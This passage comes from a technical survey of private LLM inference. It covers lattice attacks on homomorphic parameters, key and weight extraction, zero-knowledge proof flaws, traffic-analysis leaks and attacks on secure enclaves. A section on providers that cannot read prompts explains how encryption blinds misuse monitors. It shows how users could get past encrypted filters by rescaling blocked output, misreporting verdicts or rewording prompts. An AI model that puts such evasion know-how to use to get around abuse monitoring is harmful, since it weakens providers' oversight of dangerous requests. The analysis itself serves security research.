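*Careful with the Ring* (Hou and Jiang, 2026) improves hybrid attacks by using the rule Xᴺ = −1, which makes ciphertexts compact. Multiplying an equation by X shifts the entries of the key but lets the attacker keep the same random part, so the attacker can test a guess against N shifted versions of the key and needs only one to fit. Hou and Jiang show that the speedup for sparse keys grows in proportion to N.

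The attack, part of a merged paper at CRYPTO 2026, lowered the estimated security of 16 recent parameter sets with sparse keys by up to 13 bits compared with the best earlier attack, and 12 of the 16 fell below their 128-bit target. On benchmark keys that others had already broken, it was 17 to 114 times as fast as the previous best methods.

*An Improved Hybrid Dual Attack on LWE with Sparse Secrets* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) combines a dual attack with a faster way to search for part of the key. It puts a 2024 accelerated version of BGV up to 18 bits below its claimed security level. The paper's analysis indicates that the criticism of earlier dual attacks does not apply to this one for typical homomorphic parameters.

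Even 2¹¹⁰ steps are far beyond any existing computer, so neither attack exposes prompts today. But a host can store ciphertexts for decades, and the 128-bit target is meant to leave a margin in case attacks improve.

The 16 sets come from five papers on homomorphic schemes, not from encrypted language models. Whether an inference system is affected depends on how sparse its keys are and on the modulus it uses with them. A stated level of 128 bits, such as Belfort's for Bel-0, holds only against the attacks its designers considered.

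The simplest fix is to use an ordinary, dense key. In the guidelines' two examples with dense keys, bootstrapping takes 19 levels and leaves 6 or 10 for other work. If a sparse key saved four levels, the second example would have 14 left instead of 10, so switching to a dense key would make the host bootstrap about 1.4 times as often. Alternatively, the designer can double N, which more than doubles the time for each operation.

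Some systems use a sparse key only while the host raises the modulus, and a dense key otherwise. Ciphertexts under the sparse key have a small modulus, which makes them harder to attack. Designers still value sparse keys, and Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) base a faster bootstrapping method on them.

### Lattices and AI-assisted cryptanalysis

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. Claude Mythos Preview found it in about 60 hours with occasional guidance from a researcher. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size, and for the smallest version it lowers the expected work from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps. It does not affect homomorphic encryption, because it uses a symmetry of HAWK's own lattice, and HAWK relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden match between two lattices rather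 than on learning with errors.

Other AI-assisted results concern lattice problems in general. In *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the lattice cryptographer described three papers that reduced the proven time for finding the shortest vector in a lattice from about 2ⁿ to about 2^(0.7n). Peikert expected no change to security estimates because practical attacks already ran faster than that, though without a proof.

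A result that Anthropic released on November 30, 2026, is more relevant. It is a quantum algorithm for certain problems in rings with the rule Xᴺ = −1, including versions of the one behind CKKS. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's summary of the running time as

N^O(log N)

for any fixed rank, which is the number of ring elements in the key. The time grows exponentially with a power of the rank, but the rank is only 1 in CKKS. In Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, the conclusion is that these structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is impractical.

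CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, concludes that the attack takes vastly more computation than earlier attacks when used against the current US encryption and signature standards. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on lattices without ring structure. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack has an advantage only for extremely large rings, while the standards use N between 256 and 1,024.

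Encrypted language models typically use N = 65,536, which is at least 64 times as large. The published assessments focus on the standards, so it is unclear how much closer the larger N brings CKKS to the point where the attack would matter. Enlarging the ring further would be a poor defense because the exponent grows with the square of log N. Doubling N from 65,536 raises it by only 13%. Plain learning with errors avoids the ring structure but lacks the compact ciphertexts and slots that make encrypted inference feasible.

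Several claims of much stronger quantum attacks have failed. In August, Simon (2026) claimed in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* that a quantum computer could solve both the plain and ring versions of learning with errors in polynomial time. Twelve days later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that the algorithm itself cannot work, so correcting Simon's proof could not rescue it. They also released computer-checkable code for their result. A widely discussed 2024 claim by Yilei Chen had failed because of an error in the algorithm, and Apon (2025) rebutted another claim in *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing*.

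### Standards

The industry group HomomorphicEncryption.org published the first parameter tables for homomorphic encryption in 2018. Bossuat and colleagues' guidelines update them to account for newer attacks and cover larger dimensions, based on the Lattice Estimator as of August 2024. At the time, the libraries OpenFHE and SEAL still took their limits from the older tables. The guidelines are advice, not a formal standard, and Bossuat and colleagues expect to revise the figures as attacks improve.

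The guidelines support work at ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, on BFV, BGV, CKKS and two schemes of the TFHE type. ISO/IEC 4922 covers multiparty computation, with a general part from 2023 and a part on secret sharing from 2024. NIST, the American standards agency, has a broader call for threshold schemes. The second draft, from March 2025, also invites submissions on homomorphic encryption and zero-knowledge proofs. NIST plans to study the submissions before deciding what to recommend.

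Even perfect parameters would not guarantee security, because the guidelines are meant to protect ciphertexts from an attacker who never sees anything decrypted. Several known attacks begin when the attacker does see decrypted data.

### Recovering the key from decrypted results

In 2021, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that sharing the result of a CKKS decryption can reveal the secret key. Suppose the client decrypts the earlier toy ciphertext, (18, 24) and 32, and publishes the full value, 52, instead of rounding it to 5. The host still has the ciphertext, so it learns that

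18s₁ + 24s₂ = 32 − 52 (mod 97).

This is an exact equation for the key, like the one that joint decryption would reveal if no error were added. In CKKS, one ciphertext provides N such equations, which can be enough to recover the whole key.

The attacker needs both the ciphertext and the decrypted numbers at high precision. A hospital that keeps its answers private is safe from this attack. Publishing generated text is much less dangerous than publishing the model's scores, because the text shows only which tokens the client chose. The risk is greater when the client returns decrypted numbers to the host or when several organizations share a numerical result.

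The usual fix is noise flooding, which adds the same large error that protects joint decryption. To reduce what one result reveals to roughly one part in 2³⁰, the new error must be about 2³⁰ times as large as the old one, which removes about 30 bits of precision. The guidelines' CKKS examples have only 12 to 16 accurate bits after bootstrapping, so the host would have to compute far more precisely from the start. OpenFHE adds a small amount of noise by default, in case a user shares a result by accident.

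Researchers extended the attack to BFV, BGV and TFHE in 2024. Decryption in these schemes normally removes the error, but an attacker can learn about the error from a failed decryption. Suppose the attacker has an encryption of 0 with a scale of 10, multiplies it by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and learns each time whether the client still gets 0. Decryption fails once the multiplied error reaches 5 or −5. If it first fails at 3, the original error was 2 or −2, and the attacker has an almost exact equation for the key. Designers can prevent this by choosing parameters that make failures extremely rare. The guidelines list TFHE settings with failure probabilities from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻²²⁰ per bootstrapping.

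A malicious host can mount an even simpler attack by sending back part of the evaluation keys, which contain the secret key in encrypted form, in place of an answer. If the client decrypts this and lets the host see the result, the host gets the secret key. Adding noise or lowering the failure rate does not prevent this attack, so the client must keep such results private or require a proof of the computation.

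### Clients that extract the weights

In protocols that give clients shares of a model's intermediate values, a cheating client can learn the model's secret weights. Suppose a hidden neuron multiplies its input by a secret weight of −7 and then applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. An honest client that enters 1 sees only 0. A cheating client that adds 100 to its share before the ReLU step sees 93, and can subtract 100 to get the weight. In a larger layer, the client can subtract a large number from its shares of all the other neurons' values, so that ReLU turns them into 0, and then read the remaining one.

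In 2021, Ryan Lehmkuhl and colleagues developed an attack of this kind that needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack using only the model's ordinary answers. It works against two-party protocols that assume a semi-honest client, including some that are secure when that assumption holds.

Their repair, MUSE, attaches secret tags to the client's shares, similar to those described earlier for cheating servers, so that a changed share fails a check. MUSE's online phase takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as that of a comparable semi-honest protocol. A client that sends one encrypted prompt and receives only the final ciphertext has no intermediate shares to change.

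### Leaks from encryption code

Side-channel attacks use physical traces of a computation, such as its running time or power consumption. In 2022, Furkan Aydin and colleagues measured the power used by a small processor as it encrypted a message with an older version of SEAL. The code that drew random errors took different steps for positive and negative values, so a single measurement revealed enough about the errors to recover the message. The attacker had to measure the device during encryption, which usually requires physical access to the client's machine rather than the host's.

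The remedy is code whose steps and timing do not depend on secret values. Later versions of SEAL draw errors by simulating coin tosses, which is easier to do in constant time, but constant timing alone may not hide differences in power consumption.

Poor random numbers also make keys easier to recover, even when the attacker measures nothing. Wenger and colleagues recovered keys with many more nonzero entries when the software used a weak random number generator for the public part of the ciphertexts. A cryptographically secure generator prevents this.

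### Flaws in proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof guarantees only that a computation followed the rules programmers wrote into the proof system. Suppose a model must divide 864 by 16 and round down, which gives 54. The proof checks that 864 = 16 × quotient + remainder, but the programmer forgot to require a remainder below 16. The host running the model can then claim a quotient of 50, because 16 × 50 + 64 is also 864. The set of rules, called a circuit, is under-constrained, so a dishonest host can produce a valid proof of a wrong answer. Ordinary tests often miss the flaw because an honest host still enters 54. Adding the missing rule fixes it, and programmers can look for such gaps with audits and with tools that search for a second accepted answer.

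Other flaws affect the hash that replaces the hospital's random choices, a method called Fiat–Shamir. In the earlier matrix example, the hospital checked row 3 and column 2 of the claimed product C. This check combines the four entries as

2·19 − 4·22 − 3·43 + 6·50 = 121.

If the hash omits C, the host knows the row and column before it has to choose C. It can then change 22 to 25 and 50 to 52 without changing the total of 121. In 2023, Quang Dao and colleagues surveyed more than 75 codebases and found 36 implementations with this kind of error. Including the claimed result and all other public inputs in the hash corrects it.

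In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a complete hash does not always prevent false proofs. Their attack applies to a standard proof system based on GKR, the layer-by-layer method that zkComposer also uses. They build a circuit that computes the hash, so it can predict the supposedly random check and produce a false result that passes. They can adapt the attack to any hash function. For any ordinary circuit, they can also construct another that computes the same function but lets the prover produce an accepted proof of any output.

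The attack works only if the attacker can choose the circuit and the circuit is complex enough to compute the hash. A host that has to prove that it ran a fixed, ordinary transformer cannot choose the circuit, but a host that supplies its own compiled version of the model might be able to. The hospital should therefore obtain the circuit from a trusted compiler and check that the host uses that exact circuit. Designers can also choose a hash that is too complex for the circuit to compute, or have the hospital send fresh random numbers during the proof. Sending random numbers restores the original interactive protocol, but the hospital has to stay online, and the proof would not convince anyone else later.

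## What a correctly run protocol still reveals

A protocol with sound parameters, correct code and honest parties can still leak private information. The simulation definition guarantees only that each party learns nothing beyond what it can infer from its own input and output, and an output can reveal a great deal. The host also sees when the client sends a request and how long the computation takes.

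### Copying a model through its answers

Two queries are enough to recover both weights of 3x + 2, the model used earlier to show the limits of obfuscation, even if a protocol hides every intermediate step. Recovering a linear model with a thousand weights takes a thousand queries.

A client can't solve for all of a language model's weights this way because the model as a whole isn't linear, but its last step is linear. A model shaped like Llama-3-8B multiplies a vector of 4,096 numbers by a fixed matrix to get 128,256 scores, one per token in the vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same 4,096 columns, and a client that collects about 4,096 complete lists can work out the matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates. A system exposes a secret model to this attack if it sends the client all the scores so that the client can pick the next token. If the host returns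 only the chosen token, each step reveals at most 17 bits, while the weights take up about 128 billion bits.

A competitor can train its own model to imitate the answers without having the exact weights. In Xie and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, described earlier, a copy built only from final scores agreed with the original adapter on about 94% of test inputs. That was a small adapter on top of a public model, and imitating a frontier model would take far more answers. Encryption doesn't increase the number needed, and it makes the collection harder to notice because the owner can't see that a customer's prompts follow a systematic pattern.

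### Traces of the prompt and the training data

An answer can also carry traces of text it never mentions. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, told the model to keep it secret, and asked for lists of random integers. The PIN slightly changed the probabilities of the numbers in the lists. From a single list, they could tell which of four PINs was present, or that none was, with 77.2% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. Choosing among five known possibilities is much easier than finding an unknown PIN, but the result still matters to a hospital that forwards answers to an insurer. Encrypted inference can't prevent this leak, because the hospital decrypts the answer before forwarding it.

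A model's answers can also leak its training data. *CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that language models trained on genomes memorize and leak sequences from their training data. It is harder for outsiders to check whether one particular text was in a large training set. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) cites a result that the accuracy of such guesses approaches chance as the training set grows, and instead tests a whole collection of texts at once, using only the model's answers. The remedies apply during training, when the owner can remove names or add noise to get differential privacy.

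### Clues in the traffic

Ordinary chatbots send their answers over encrypted connections, usually one or a few tokens at a time. The encryption adds a fixed amount to the length of each piece, so "no" travels in a smaller packet than "pneumonia". In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested what an eavesdropper could learn from this. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, mixed in more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the packets. For 17 of the models, they project that an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of the money-laundering conversations without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned that topic.

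In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models and more than 2,800 sessions in which several AI agents worked on a task together. They identified the model from traffic alone with 97.7% accuracy. They also tested clues separately, so it is possible to judge which would still be available under homomorphic encryption. The first two rows of the table give McDonald and Bar Or's results for GPT-4o mini, on a scale where 100% means finding every target without a false alarm. The other rows give Pouryousef and colleagues' accuracy.

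| Clue | Result on ordinary traffic | Under homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the streamed pieces | Topic: 98.3% | Disappears; each token's ciphertext has the same size |
| Intervals between the pieces | Topic: 75.4% | Disappears if the host follows a fixed schedule |
| Size of the request | One of six kinds of prompt: 51.7% (chance 16.7%) | Remains, as the prompt's length |
| Total volume of the answer | One of six kinds of prompt: 37.1% (chance 16.7%) | Remains, as the number of tokens |
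| Timing and order of agents' model calls | One of ten tasks: 54.0 to 58.7% (chance 10%) | Largely remains |

Encrypted inference thus removes the most informative clue to the topic. The intervals become uniform because the host does the same arithmetic whatever the words are. Kanpak and Unat leave timing attacks out of their security analysis because the sequence of operations and the memory addresses in AR-HE, their system for encrypted text generation, depend only on public values.

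The number of tokens can be sensitive. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work in which it revealed the target language of a translation or the category a model had assigned to a text. In Bel-0, streaming adds about 9 kilobytes of traffic per token, so an eavesdropper who sees only the total traffic could estimate the answer's length. Belfort acknowledges that the host also sees the time of the request and the network address it came from. A burst of requests from a hospital's address at three in the morning might suggest an emergency, even to someone who can't read the requests.

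### Padding and what it costs

If every client pads its prompt to the same length and requests the same number of tokens, the host can no longer tell a short question from a long one or see when the model finished. Kanpak and Unat's client already fixes the number of tokens in advance. But each token generated after the answer ends still takes a full pass through the model. A 20-token answer in a 100-token run wastes 80 passes, which take about 12 hours at AR-HE's 544 seconds per token and 47 seconds at Bel-0's speed.

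Grouping requests by length and padding each to its group's maximum wastes less than padding them all to the same length. *OTRO* (2026), a design for hiding how a prompt is split into tokens inside trusted hardware, uses this method to obscure the prompt's length. With groups of up to 32, 64 and 128 tokens, a 70-token prompt would be padded to 128, and the host would learn only that it had between 65 and 128 tokens.

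On ordinary services, adding random-length text or fake packets is less effective than using a fixed length. For GPT-4o mini, McDonald and Bar Or found that adding random-length text to each piece lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Injecting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

Padding doesn't hide the client's network address or the time of a request. A non-colluding relay like Apple's can hide the address. A client can hide the time by sending requests on a fixed schedule, which suits overnight summaries but not urgent questions. Each decoy sent to fill a gap in the schedule would take as much computation as a real request.

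Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains several feed-forward parts, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The number of tokens sent to each expert can also reveal information about the input. In CipherGenome, which runs a genome model with 15 billion weights, the client chooses two of eight experts for each token and sends the encrypted values to the servers that hold them. The servers can't read the values, but they can count them. From these counts alone, Yang and Liu could tell which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. Padding every expert's batch to the size of the largest in its layer reduced this to 8.9% but increased the time for 1,024 tokens from 6.85 to 8.23 seconds. If the host chose the experts under encryption instead, it wouldn't know which ones a token needed, so it would have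 to run all eight, four times as many as necessary.

### The client's software, tools and the wrong model

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined consumer software that runs language models on the user's machine, and recovered prompts from memory after the model had finished. Ordinary processing had created several copies of the text, which the software kept in memory. Encrypted inference moves the model off the user's machine, but the text box, the tokenizer and the decryption key stay on the client, where an intruder could exploit similar leftover copies.

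Tool use leaks further information. If a model needs a web search to check a drug interaction, the host can't run the search because it can't read the query. The client has to decrypt the query, send it to the search engine, encrypt the results and return them to the host. The search engine then sees the query that was hidden from the host, unless it offers private search of the kind described earlier. The host also learns when the model pauses for outside information.

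The host may also run a different model from the one it promised. The proofs described earlier can detect this, but *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) uses the privacy protocol itself for a quicker check. In one version, the client hides sentinel tokens at random positions in its prompt and uses them to check which model ran. Another version, which uses SIGMA to compute on secret shares, was about 15 times as fast as the leading zero-knowledge method for one pass of Llama-2-7B.

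### A provider that cannot read the prompts

The secrecy that protects a patient's record also protects someone planning a cyberattack. Providers usually look for misuse by examining prompts, answers or the model's internal values. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier to read a large model's activations at every token. With the monitors calibrated to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages in their tests, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. With 64 simultaneous users, the classifier reduced output by 0.6% and used one additional GPU. Under encryption, the host can read neither the text nor the activations, so it cannot use either kind of monitor.

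The host also can't compare requests. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-duplicates of refused prompts and for sudden shifts from harmless questions to requests for code execution or sensitive data. Anthropic retains prompts for its most capable models partly to find such patterns. A host could retain ciphertexts too, but investigators could read them only with the user's key.

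### Filtering what nobody can read

The host can run a filter on the encrypted prompt, since a filter is another model. *Updates on HEIR homomorphic encryption* (Kun, 2026) describes Google's compiler for programs that run on encrypted data and gives timings for small classifiers. A three-layer detector for credit card fraud took 2 seconds on one CPU thread, compared with 0.5 milliseconds without encryption. A larger recommendation model took about half a second on a GPU, compared with 10 milliseconds unencrypted on a CPU. A filter of that size would add little to the time an encrypted language model needs, but using a second language model as the filter could double the computation or more.

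The verdict comes out encrypted under the user's key, so the host can't read it. The host could still use it to block the answer. If v is 1 for a forbidden prompt and 0 for any other, the host multiplies the encrypted answer by 1 − v, and a forbidden prompt returns only zeros. The verdict has to be almost exactly 0 or 1, which takes a steep polynomial and more levels. At v = 0.98, the user would receive 2% of each number and could multiply by 50 to restore the answer. Even when this works, the host never learns that it blocked anything, so it can't close the account, and the user can reword the prompt until a version gets through.

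The user has to decrypt the verdict and report it to the host, and a dishonest user will report that the filter found nothing. Kun's remedy is a zero-knowledge proof that the reported value is the correct decryption of the host's ciphertext. Kun has heard that this is possible but still difficult to scale to CKKS, and notes that it adds delay. The reported verdict also gives the host one bit of information about every prompt, and the host decides what that bit means. A filter for malware and a filter for a dissident's name produce the same kind of verdict. Users would therefore want the filter published, but attackers could then test their wording against it in advance.

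Alternatively, the client can check the prompt before encrypting it. This adds very little time, but the user controls the machine and can remove the check. The client could also prove that it ran the check on the prompt it encrypted, but proving even one pass of a small model like GPT-2 takes far longer than running it. *SECNEURON* (2025), which concerns models that people run themselves, notes that ordinary safeguards assume honest enforcement. It instead encrypts parts of the model so that each user can decrypt only the abilities they have permission to use. A host could similarly offer most customers a model that can't write code, but this would hinder honest programmers as well as attackers.

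FuseFSS makes private inference faster, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge could hinder abuse monitoring. They suggest verified accounts, request limits, and audits at authorized points where the system deliberately reveals results. A hospital could audit its own staff's answers, but a person acting alone would have to audit themselves. A cap of 1,000 prompts a month would obstruct someone trying to copy the model but hardly affect someone who needs one dangerous answer. Verification also requires users to give up anonymity, and determined users can open several accounts.

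### The case for each side

Advocates of encrypted inference argue that readable data is dangerous even when the provider is honest. De Poorter writes for Belfort that a promise can't prevent a breach, an acquisition or a change in terms. Proton, which like Belfort sells privacy, makes a similar case in its *Lumo security model*. It says an intruder on its email servers would find only unreadable messages, but grants that full end-to-end encryption is harder for AI. Kun adds the risks of insiders and court-ordered searches, and cites Google Maps, which moved its location history onto users' phones in late 2024, at least partly because American police had been using warrants to obtain it.

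Alfano and colleagues at the model developer Reflection AI argue that a model able to help someone secure a system can also help someone break into it, so the provider has to recognize when a user moves from defense to attack. Kun (2026), in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, concedes that end-to-end encryption stops providers from detecting spam and viruses, and presents homomorphic encryption as a way to restore such features. That works well for spam because the user wants the filter and has no reason to misreport the result, but a user who wants help with an attack does have a reason to misreport it.

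Some providers have already accepted that they can't see their business customers' data. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes a service on trusted hardware where neither Cohere's staff nor the cloud provider can read the data, and where monitoring tools don't expose prompts or responses. Each installation serves a single customer, so Cohere still knows which organization is responsible for its use.

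How much monitoring society loses depends on the model. Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download and use without a filter, so encrypting the prompts gives an attacker little new. Privacy and monitoring conflict most for the most capable closed models, where the provider's checks may be the main obstacle to misuse.

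## Combining cryptography with trusted hardware

The trusted hardware behind services such as Cohere's isolates a protected area from the machine's own operating system and administrators. The area is called an enclave, or a confidential virtual machine if it holds a complete operating system. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that never leave the chip. It also signs a report of the software it has loaded, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. In a process called attestation, the hospital's computer uses this report to check the software before sending a record. Recent Nvidia GPUs extend the protection to the model itself and encrypt their traffic with the processor and one another.

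In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that confidential computing slowed well-configured inference on B200 GPUs by only about 1 to 3%, and training by 10 to 13%. On a single GPU, unmodified inference software lost 35 to 39%, because it had to wait for each token to come back from the GPU before preparing the next step. Each command to the GPU also took about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test, sending 181 commands one by one made each step take 2.41 times as long as without protection, while bundling them reduced the factor to 1.04. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing. On an older H100, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that two models produced 17.7% and 21.1% more tokens per second with protection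 switched off.

### Attacks on secure processors

In October 2025, researchers released TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), it was the first such attack on DDR5, the current type of server memory. Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had targeted the older DDR4 a few weeks earlier. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their device for under $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes.

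The traffic is encrypted, but the same data always gives the same ciphertext at a given address. To sign something, the software fills a table, then picks entries from it according to successive pieces of the secret key. Suppose entries 0 to 3 have the ciphertexts P, Q, R and S. If the attacker then sees the software read R, which is entry 2, they know that two bits of the key are 10, the binary form of 2.

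Chuang and colleagues used this method to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for any computer, including one with no protection, so a dishonest host needs to break only one processor. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 worth of parts to build a device that drops writes to memory. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel machines, this let them switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. They could also make a virtual machine with a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one. Someone has to install the device once, which a technician, a supplier or a government with a court order could do.

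Some attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines that reroutes the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, so critical protections are never set up. The host can then read and change the protected memory or forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another software attack, which samples data that AMD's confidential virtual machines leave in the processor's cache.

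Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will stop physical attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that an update can't fix the memory encryption in its current processors. A hospital that uses trusted hardware therefore gets nearly full speed but has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the building, who may work for the host.

### Masked inputs on an untrusted GPU

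In 2018, enclaves ran only on ordinary processors, and Intel's version, SGX, had just 128 megabytes of protected memory. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, kept the activation functions in the enclave and sent the matrix products to an unprotected GPU. Suppose the weight matrix W has the rows (2, 3) and (4, 5), the private input x is (7, 5), and all arithmetic is modulo 101:

1. Before the input arrives, the enclave draws a random mask r = (60, 20) and computes Wr = (79, 37).
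2. It sends the GPU the masked input, x + r = (67, 25).
3. The GPU returns W(x + r) = (7, 90).
4. The enclave subtracts Wr and gets (29, 53), which is correct because W(x + r) − Wr = Wx.

The GPU receives only random-looking numbers, provided the enclave uses each mask once. The enclave can also check the GPU's work. It keeps a secret random vector, say s = (3, 10), and calculates sW = (46, 59) in advance. It then compares 3·29 + 10·53 with 46·7 + 59·5, which both equal 617. If the GPU had returned a result that led to 54 instead of 53, the first sum would be 627. A false result passes this check with a probability of at most 1 in 101, and real systems use much larger numbers.

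For image networks, Slalom had 4 to 11 times the throughput of running everything in the enclave. This figure excludes computing Wr in advance, which takes as much work as the original product, so the method suits a service with quiet periods between bursts of requests. The matrix must also be known in advance, so the method can't be used for the products in attention, where both factors depend on the prompt.

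An attacker who compromises the enclave gets the prompt and the answer. The host can read the weights even if the enclave stays secure. Intel is also phasing out the enclave hardware, SGX, and moving to TDX, its technology for confidential virtual machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

### Encrypted products on an untrusted accelerator

*Bifrost* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption where Slalom uses masks. An enclave on the processor holds the decryption key and computes softmax and the other nonlinear functions on decrypted values, while a GPU multiplies CKKS ciphertexts by the weight matrices. When a ciphertext runs out of levels, the enclave decrypts and re-encrypts it, which replaces bootstrapping. A second version, Bifrost+, processes the whole prompt inside the enclave and uses homomorphic encryption only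 while generating the answer.

| Version | Model | Reported speedup | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bifrost | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 9.25 times | Estimate |
| Bifrost | Llama-3-8B | 9.91 times, to 283.2 seconds | Estimate |
| Bifrost+ | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 14.6 to 45.8 times, first token only | Direct run |
| Bifrost+ | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 15.3 to 53.4 times, first token only | Direct run |

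The direct runs mainly measure the time saved by not encrypting the prompt's computation, because the first token depends on that stage. They indicate little about the speed of a long answer.

An attacker who breaks into the enclave gets the prompt, the answer and the decryption key. The encryption protects the hospital only from someone who controls the GPU or its software but cannot break into the processor beside it.

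### Enclaves as dealers for multiparty computation

An enclave can act as the dealer that supplies triples and keys to two servers computing on secret shares. Like any dealer, it never receives the prompt.

Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues built such a system, Otak, across Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds (*Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, 2020). The enclaves make the keys for function secret sharing, while the servers make the multiplication triples themselves. For image and speech models, the combined cost of computing and network use is 5.4 to 385 times lower than with earlier two-server systems. For a related kind of preparation, *Silentflow* (2025) reduces the enclave's role further, to supplying only short random seeds and a few starting values that the parties expand outside it.

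With one enclave per server, a server that broke into its own enclave could learn the masks and read the prompt without the other server's help. Otak therefore gives each server three enclaves from different manufacturers, which generate the keys jointly, so breaking into one type of enclave leaks nothing. This assumes that the manufacturers' products fail independently, but TEE.fail and DDRop each affect both Intel and AMD. Otak also assumes that the servers follow the protocol.

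### Attestation in place of a proof

Homomorphic encryption alone doesn't let a client, such as a hospital, check that the host ran the right model. In *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, Drean, Jepsen and colleagues (2024) estimate that proving this cryptographically adds four to six orders of magnitude of overhead to the encrypted computation. Their system, Argos, instead uses attestation from trusted hardware, which adds about 3% overhead.

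In Argos, a small trusted program on the host isolates the encrypted computation and keeps a running hash of the program, its inputs and its outputs. At the end, a separate security chip signs the hash. The main processor holds no secrets that spying software could steal, because the data is encrypted and the signing key is in the other chip. The client does not need to check the signature until just before it decrypts the answer.

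An attacker who read the memory traffic, as in TEE.fail, would gain nothing here. A device that drops memory writes, like the one in DDRop, might still alter the computation, and Drean and colleagues exclude such faults. If the hardware protection fails, the host can return a false answer, but the prompt stays encrypted unless the host also recovers the client's key by sending malformed ciphertexts, as described earlier. Drean and colleagues tested Argos on ordinary processors, using private lookups and similar tasks. For an encrypted language model, the protection would also need to cover the GPUs.

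*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes backing up attestation with occasional zero-knowledge proofs. The model runs on readable data in a confidential GPU, and the host must generate proofs for a random sample of fewer than 1% of its answers. At the 388 seconds that zkLLM took for Llama-2-7B, checking 1% of answers would add an average of about 4 seconds of proving per answer. A host that falsified 500 answers would have a 0.7% chance of escaping every check, but the chance rises to 99% for a host that falsified a single diagnosis. The proofs don't protect confidentiality, so if the hardware's security is broken, the host can read every prompt. Chan and colleagues work for a company in this field, and their performance results come from simulations.

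### Releasing keys only to attested machines

Attestation can extend split custody to the machine that loads the weights:

1. The machine starts the agreed software in an enclave, and the software creates a new pair of keys.
2. The processor signs a report with the software's hash and the new public key.
3. Each holder of a key share checks the report and encrypts its share with that public key.
4. The enclave combines the shares and decrypts the weights.

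An attacker who breaks the trusted hardware gets the weights. Requiring more key holders doesn't help, because one forged attestation report can convince them all. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the danger on Secret Network, a blockchain system in which every participating machine's enclave held the same master key. They extracted one machine's private key and used it to obtain the master key. Giving each machine a separate key would limit how much user data one breach exposes, but any machine that runs a complete model still holds all of its weights.

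A genuine attestation report can also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, that tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

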